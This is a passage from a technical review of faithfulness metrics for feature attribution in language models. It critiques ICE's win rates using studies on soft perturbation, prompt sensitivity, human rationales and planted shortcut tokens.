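Both gradient methods beat random on SST-2, but ICE's gradient rationales average slightly below chance there. Neither method beat random on AG News, although the results there vary with the editor. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly, whereas the rankings from deleting, masking and hiding tokens agreed poorly with one another. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh see this as an argument for rewriting. However, the editors all learned the same task from the same kind of examples, so some agreement was to be expected. An editor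 may also flip the label without changing what the model relied on in the original text.

### Soft perturbation

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced soft perturbation, which sets randomly chosen numbers in each token's embedding to zero instead of removing whole tokens. The token's importance score determines the share set to zero. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80 percent of its embedding in the sufficiency test and loses about 80 percent in the comprehensiveness test.

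They counted how often an attribution method did better than random scores on the same text, which is in effect a win rate with one random comparison. The table gives average percentages over four datasets for BERT-type models.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 40.4 | 52.5 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
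| Input×Gradient | 35.8 | 52.6 | 30.0 | 44.4 |

Soft perturbation removed attention's lead in comprehensiveness and cut its lead in sufficiency from 10.0 points to 3.5. Ties probably explain some of the scores below 50, because the formulas Zhao and Aletras use treat any increase in the prediction score as no change.

This test can be distorted when methods keep different amounts of text. In Huang and Chan's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on IMDB, random scores kept 80 words on average, while saliency kept 21 and attention 17. Random scores therefore got the best sufficiency, at 0.132, compared with 0.087 for saliency and 0.052 for attention. When Huang and Chan corrected for this and combined results over shares of text from 5 to 95 percent, attention beat random scores on IMDB for both of their models.

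Attention also had better corrected sufficiency than saliency and Input×Gradient on both sentiment datasets for both models, though sometimes by as little as 0.004. It did less well on comprehensiveness, where it trailed both gradient methods on both sentiment datasets for one model. But in Huang and Chan's ordinary tests, attention led on sentiment for both deletion and insertion.

Huang and Chan also ran a variant with fixed attention, which prevents self-repair in the softmax. The model reuses the attention weights from the unaltered text, so only the information that tokens pass on changes. On SST-2, attention's lead over Input×Gradient in sufficiency then shrank to 0.003 or less, and on IMDB attention fell behind both gradient methods for one of the models. They conclude that some words with high attention have little effect on the output.

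Attention has a clearer lead on sentiment with the largest model tested, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The table shows corrected scores with normal attention, and higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: attention | Saliency | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Saliency | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.735 | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.211 | 0.165 | 0.182 |
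| SST-2 | 0.676 | 0.630 | 0.595 | 0.334 | 0.280 | 0.308 |
| BoolQ | 0.509 | 0.537 | 0.427 | 0.472 | 0.489 | 0.496 |

Saliency does better than attention on BoolQ, as it did for the smaller models in the deletion test. On both sentiment datasets, saliency scores worse than random on comprehensiveness. So the pattern in ICE's sentiment results also appears in a much larger model and with a different way of damaging the text, although the gap between saliency and random is small.

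### Rationale length

Basu and Chakraborty varied the length of the rationale only for GPT-2 and LFM2, on French and German text. These are two of the results, with win rates in percent:

| Share of tokens kept | GPT-2, German: attention | Gradient | LFM2, French: attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.2 | 54.5 | 76.6 | 60.2 |
| 20% | 52.7 | 46.2 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| 30% | 57.0 | 49.7 | 66.2 | 71.8 |
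| 40% | 61.7 | 47.1 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| 50% | 66.6 | 42.0 | 79.1 | 78.1 |

In both cases, the leading method changes with rationale length. For GPT-2, gradients lead by 7.3 points at 10 percent, and attention leads by 24.6 points at 50 percent. For LFM2, attention leads at 10 percent, gradients lead at 20 and 30 percent, and the two are about level after that. GPT-2's French scores, by contrast, stay between 47.6 and 50.2 percent at every length. Basu and Chakraborty call 20 percent a middle ground, but these results don't show that it is a neutral choice. Without a similar test on English text or on the larger models, we can't tell whether attention's lead in the main results depends on using 20 percent.

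The scores also vary between runs that should be the same. GPT-2's gradient win rate on German at 20 percent is 46.2 here and 34.2 in the main results, and its French scores differ even more.

### Prompts

Changing the prompt makes an even larger difference, at least for GPT-2, the only model for which Basu and Chakraborty varied it. The table shows three datasets, and its last column is attention's win rate minus the gradient win rate.

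| Dataset | Prompt | Accuracy | Attention | Gradient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | standard | 52% | 72.7 | 62.0 | +10.7 |
| SST-2 | minimal | 59% | 43.4 | 55.2 | −11.8 |
| SST-2 | question | 72% | 47.3 | 46.3 | +1.0 |
| SST-2 | completion | 64% | 67.5 | 64.6 | +2.9 |
| SST-2 | quoted | 74% | 60.3 | 50.3 | +10.0 |
| AG News | standard | 47% | 71.1 | 48.8 | +22.3 |
| AG News | minimal | 65% | 62.8 | 67.9 | −5.1 |
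| AG News | question | 73% | 58.9 | 47.3 | +11.6 |
| e-SNLI | standard | 31% | 63.7 | 14.7 | +49.0 |
| e-SNLI | verb | 31% | 95.5 | 24.0 | +71.5 |
| e-SNLI | true/false/unknown | 34% | 65.9 | 68.6 | −2.7 |

Attention leads with eight of these eleven prompts, but gradients lead with one prompt on each dataset. The biggest differences are on e-SNLI, where GPT-2 is no better than guessing among three labels. Win rates there mostly reflect how the model reacts to the form of the prompt, so a lead of 71.5 points is weak evidence of how a capable model compares two sentences. With the three prompts whose accuracy is above 70 percent, attention leads by 1.0, 10.0 and 11.6 points.

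On IMDB the two methods are never more than 2.1 points apart, but the accuracies are odd. With one prompt, GPT-2 classified only 2 percent of the reviews correctly in a task with two possible answers. Either the scoring failed or nearly all the sampled reviews had the same label and GPT-2 predicted the other.

Even with the standard prompt, the experiment doesn't always reproduce the main results. The AG News scores match to within 0.3 points, but attention's score is 72.7 on SST-2 instead of 60.6, and 60.2 on IMDB instead of 44.0. Basu and Chakraborty don't explain these gaps, which are larger than most of the differences between attention and gradients in their main results. A larger model that can do the task may well be less sensitive to the prompt's wording, but nobody has tested that for these win rates.

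### Other languages

ICE also covers sentiment datasets in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. With deletion, attention's win rates range from 15.8 percent for GPT-2 on French to 82.7 percent for Qwen on German, and no model scores highest in every language. Switching to infill moves nine of 39 scores across the 55 percent line, about the same rate as for English. DeepSeek's score on German falls the most, from 43.2 to 12.0 percent. On Arabic, DeepSeek produced no valid output with deletion but scored 80.0 percent with infill.

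Attention's lead is less consistent outside English. Mistral's attention rationales beat its gradient rationales by 32.7 points on Arabic, but gradient rationales lead by 14.3 points for Mistral on Turkish and by 13.8 points for LFM2 on French.

Each language has its own dataset, so a low score may be due to the texts and not the language. To separate the two, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English SST-2 reviews into French and German and tested attention again. GPT-2's score rose from 15.8 percent on the original French data to 37.6 percent on the French translations, and fell from 52.4 to 34.1 percent in German. The gap between the languages shrank from 36.6 points to 3.5, so most of it must have come from the datasets, or from whatever caused the discrepancy in GPT-2's French scores.

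The translations also allow a comparison that Basu and Chakraborty don't make. GPT-2's attention rationales scored 60.6 percent on SST-2 in English, over 20 points more than on translated reviews from the same dataset, so the language or the quality of the translation seems to matter. GPT-2 scores 65.4 percent in Hindi, which its tokenizer splits far more finely than French or German. That is evidence against one possible explanation for the lower scores, that the tokenizer splits French and German words into more pieces than English ones and so spreads a word's importance over several tokens.

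## Do win rates agree with other standards of a good rationale?

ICE's win rates are almost uncorrelated with how well a rationale matches the words people marked. This is weak evidence about whether win rates measure faithfulness, because people and models may rely on different words. A better standard is the words a model has to rely on because researchers designed the task that way. Three studies have tested attribution methods this way, but none computed a win rate.

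### Words that people marked

Basu and Chakraborty compared rationales for e-SNLI with the words annotators had marked. They measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the example with five and ten children, annotators marked "five" and "ten". If the rationale is "ten", "children" and "playing", one word is in both sets and four are in at least one, so the overlap is 0.25.

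They then calculated the correlation between overlap and win rate across texts:

| Model | Attention | Texts | Gradient | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.016 | 462 | −0.018 | 493 |
| DeepSeek | 0.033 | 370 | 0.019 | 487 |
| Mistral | 0.016 | 351 | 0.012 | 485 |

All six correlations are practically zero. With about 400 texts, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.14, which would mean that overlap accounts for only 2 percent of the variation in win rates. It would have detected a correlation of 0.05 only about one time in six. So there could be a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

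Basu and Chakraborty see this as consistent with faithfulness and plausibility being different. But a worthless measure would produce the same result, since random numbers don't correlate with human marks either. A valid measure of faithfulness should correlate with overlap only if the model relied on the same words as people. We would have to know which words the model relied on to tell whether a correlation of zero supports the win rate or counts against it.

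The dataset makes the result even harder to interpret because annotators marked words that justify the correct label, while the win rate concerns the model's own answer. GPT-2 got most e-SNLI examples wrong, so the marked words usually justify an answer it didn't give. Mistral may have had the same problem, since an instruction-trained Mistral 7B got only 31 percent right when Fayyaz and colleagues tested it on e-SNLI.

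Fayyaz and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they trained their models on the task. They had each method choose as many words as people had marked in each text, so the overlap score is roughly the percentage of marked words that the method found. The table compares this score with the percentage of the model's answers that changed when they masked the chosen words.

| Words chosen by | Mistral 7B: overlap | Changed | Llama 2 7B: overlap | Changed | Llama 3 8B: overlap | Changed |
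|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 42.1 | 43.7 | 32.9 | 31.3 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Saliency | 49.7 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 44.6 | 45.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 42.7 | 41.3 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 49.2 | 46.0 |
| Random choice | 26.5 | 27.0 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| People | 100 | 50.0 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 | 51.0 |

The two standards rank the methods almost identically. Masking the words that people marked changed at least as many answers as masking the words chosen by any attribution method. Plausible words therefore seem to be a fairly good guide to what these models use, once the models can do the task. ICE's correlations compare texts rather than methods, so these results don't contradict them. The results do count against ICE's ranking on e-SNLI, where attention had higher win rates than gradients for six of seven models. Here saliency beats attention by both standards for all three models,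 although this test removes words instead of keeping them.

### Planted evidence

The design of a task can sometimes establish which words a model used, though human marks can't. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Nothing else in a review predicted its label, so a model that got over 97 percent of test reviews right must have relied on the articles.

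In a BiLSTM with an attention layer, like the networks in the early debate about attention, articles received 8.6 percent of the attention. They were the only informative words and made up 7.9 percent of all words. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3 percent, so attention hardly distinguished them from the rest.

In a second experiment, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, and those in the other half were random. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, so retraining the same network could give a completely different explanation. When the informative articles came second, they received 12.0 percent and the uninformative ones received 12.6 percent. The attention may have gone to neighbouring words whose vectors already contained information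 about the articles.

Zhou and colleagues tested gradients only on images, but Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested them on text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They added artificial tokens to some of the training examples and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another added token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

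To check that the models used the planted tokens, the models were tested on texts whose labels depended only on those tokens. They got nearly all of these right, while models trained on the original data got half right. For SST-2, the table gives precision, which is the share of the top-scoring tokens that were planted. Precision is measured on the top token for the simplest version and on the top two for the others.

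| Model | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Input×Gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | Input×Gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The gradient norm (saliency) found almost every planted token in BERT, but only about half of them in the LSTM when two tokens mattered. Input×Gradient did much better in the LSTM than in BERT. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the values in BERT's gradient instead of taking the norm, positive and negative values cancelled out, and precision on SST-2 fell to between 0.41 and 0.45. So a "gradient" method may nearly always find the right word or usually miss it, depending on the version, and ICE doesn't specify which version it used. Bastings and colleagues didn't test attention.

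In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) compared attention and gradients on six language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts in which most examples fit two rules and only one showed which rule was correct. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. They added up each method's scores over the tokens of each example and checked whether the deciding example ranked first or in the top two.

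Attention generally did poorly. The gradient norm often beat attention, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, but gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Three of the six tasks were hard for every method. One of these required determining whether the answer depended on the verb or on the type of object.

Deleting one example at a time worked best, as one would expect when the task is impossible without the deciding example. For Gemma 2 2B, deletion ranked that example in the top two 93.1 percent of the time on the adding task, but only 52.5 to 59.0 percent of the time on four others, apparently because the model had a default rule. In one task, without the deciding example, it got 98.0 percent of the answers right when its default was correct and 0.5 percent when it wasn't. If deletion finds the example whenever the default is wrong and otherwise does no better than chance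 (20 percent for the top two of ten), it should succeed about 60 percent of the time, which is close to the actual figures.

It's debatable whether deletion failed in those cases. The deciding example was logically necessary to solve the task, but the model would have given the same answer without it. Planted evidence is therefore a reliable standard only if researchers also check that the model's answer depends on it for each text.

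### Can the measures recognise a faithful explanation?

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tests the measures of faithfulness themselves. It compares their diagnosticity, the probability that a measure gives the more faithful of two explanations a higher score. Zhao and Aletras explain that the study treats random explanations as unfaithful and the others as faithful. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity. Measures that use probabilities also did better than those that count changed answers, because removing the most important token rarely changes a transformer's answer.

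Diagnosticity against random explanations can't validate a win rate because it is itself a win rate, with one random comparison per text, and it assumes that the attribution method's explanations are better than random ones. If gradient rationales were worse than random ones, a measure that correctly detected this would get a low diagnosticity score.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) avoids this assumption by editing the information stored in a model. One edit makes Rihanna a researcher and another makes her a lawyer. Both edited versions answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful to the first version but not to the second, so for the first version, a good measure should score it above the explanation that she is a lawyer.

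The study's explanations are sentences rather than sets of input tokens, so it doesn't test win rates directly. Two of its seven measures resemble deletion. Early Answering cuts the model's written reasoning short, and Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with ellipses. Both measure how much the prediction changes. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should leave the prediction the same if the explanation is faithful. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the faithful explanation scored better on each measure, for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

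| Task | Early Answering: Qwen | Gemma | Filler Tokens: Qwen | Gemma | Paraphrasing: Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 75.2 | 41.6 | 82.4 | 28.0 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Analogies | 50.1 | 30.0 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 50.9 |
| Counting objects | 46.8 | 28.6 | 43.2 | 26.6 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Multi-step questions | 49.0 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |

The two deletion-like measures average 46.0 and 48.7 percent over the eight tests, slightly below chance. Paraphrasing averages 55.4 percent and is significantly better than chance in five of the eight. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that Early Answering may score poorly because cutting an explanation short can leave nonsensical sentences, which is an instance of the out-of-distribution problem.

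Some of the failures could be due to the edits. A successfully edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models did this nearly always for fact checking but less than half the time for analogies, so the analogy scores are weak evidence against the measures. The fact-checking scores are stronger evidence, and on that task both deletion-like measures did well for Qwen but worse than chance for Gemma.

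When Early Answering recorded only whether the answer changed, its score for Qwen on fact checking fell from 75.2 to 3.0 percent, because the two explanations usually tied and a tie counts as a failure, as it does in ICE.

A measure can also mislead when there is nothing to explain. In the models that Kamp and colleagues trained on random labels, keeping one punctuation mark out of 20 tokens gave sufficiency scores between −0.07 and 0.00 for all six attribution methods. These scores look excellent only because the model was as unsure with one token as with all 20. A win rate should avoid this mistake, because random tokens would be equally sufficient and the win rate would be near the chance level of 47.5 percent. But it could exaggerate a trivial effect. If keeping only the first token always raised the score by 0.001, a method that always chose the first token would win nearly every comparison.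 Kamp and colleagues suggest treating scores near zero as a sign that the model has found nothing to exploit, which would be a sensible check before calculating a win rate.

### ICE's "known-outcome" cases

Basu and Chakraborty say that their check of agreement between deletion and retrieval infill uses cases with independently verifiable outcomes, but neither the successes nor the failures qualify. The successes count as faithful only because their win rates are high, which is circular. The failures are the four film reviews in which gradients selected "a" or "uses", and they count as failures because those words look wrong, which is a judgement of plausibility. Relying on plausibility is especially awkward here because the same paper finds no detectable relationship between win rates and human marks, and concludes that plausibility benchmarks don't seem to measure faithfulness. The word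 "Posting" also looked like a poor reason to classify a message as atheist, but the classifier relied on it.

### The missing experiment

A better validation would be to calculate win rates for attention and gradient rationales from a language model trained on reviews with planted evidence. Researchers could give the reviews random labels, as Zhou and colleagues did, and insert an artificial token for each label, as Bastings and colleagues did. Both labels need a token, or the model could predict one label from the absence of the other's token. The trained model should classify nearly all new reviews correctly with the planted token and about half of them correctly without it.

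It is possible to work out what the win rates should be. Suppose each text has 20 tokens, the rationale has four, and only the planted token affects the answer. One random set in five contains that token. A rationale that also contains it should beat the other 80 percent of sets, plus half of those that contain the token if tiny differences decide those comparisons. That makes 90 percent. The same reasoning gives the other expected win rates:

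| What the model needs | What the rationale contains | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One planted token | The token | 90% |
| One planted token | Only other tokens | 40% |
| Two planted tokens together | Both | 98% |
| Two planted tokens together | One or neither | 48% |

If a method finds the single planted token in a share p of the texts, its average win rate should be 40 + 50p percent. Random choice finds it in a fifth of the texts, which gives 50 percent. To reach ICE's 60 percent cutoff for "faithful", a method needs to find the token in only two fifths of the texts, so it could pass while missing the one word that matters in most of them. With two planted tokens, a rationale that contains one of them would typically score 48 percent, which counts as anti-faithful under ICE.

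These figures assume that the model handles fragments sensibly. If the actual win rates were very different, the operator would be distorting the test, and researchers could see whether deletion or infill distorted it more. They could also check whether attention or gradients found the planted tokens more often, and whether that method had the higher win rate. One planted word is an easier case than a review in which dozens of words matter a little, so success here wouldn't guarantee success on ordinary text.

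The experiment would also be fairly quick. Ye and colleagues needed about two hours to fine-tune their smallest model on each task, and Basu and Chakraborty report that their test takes about 15 minutes per model and dataset.
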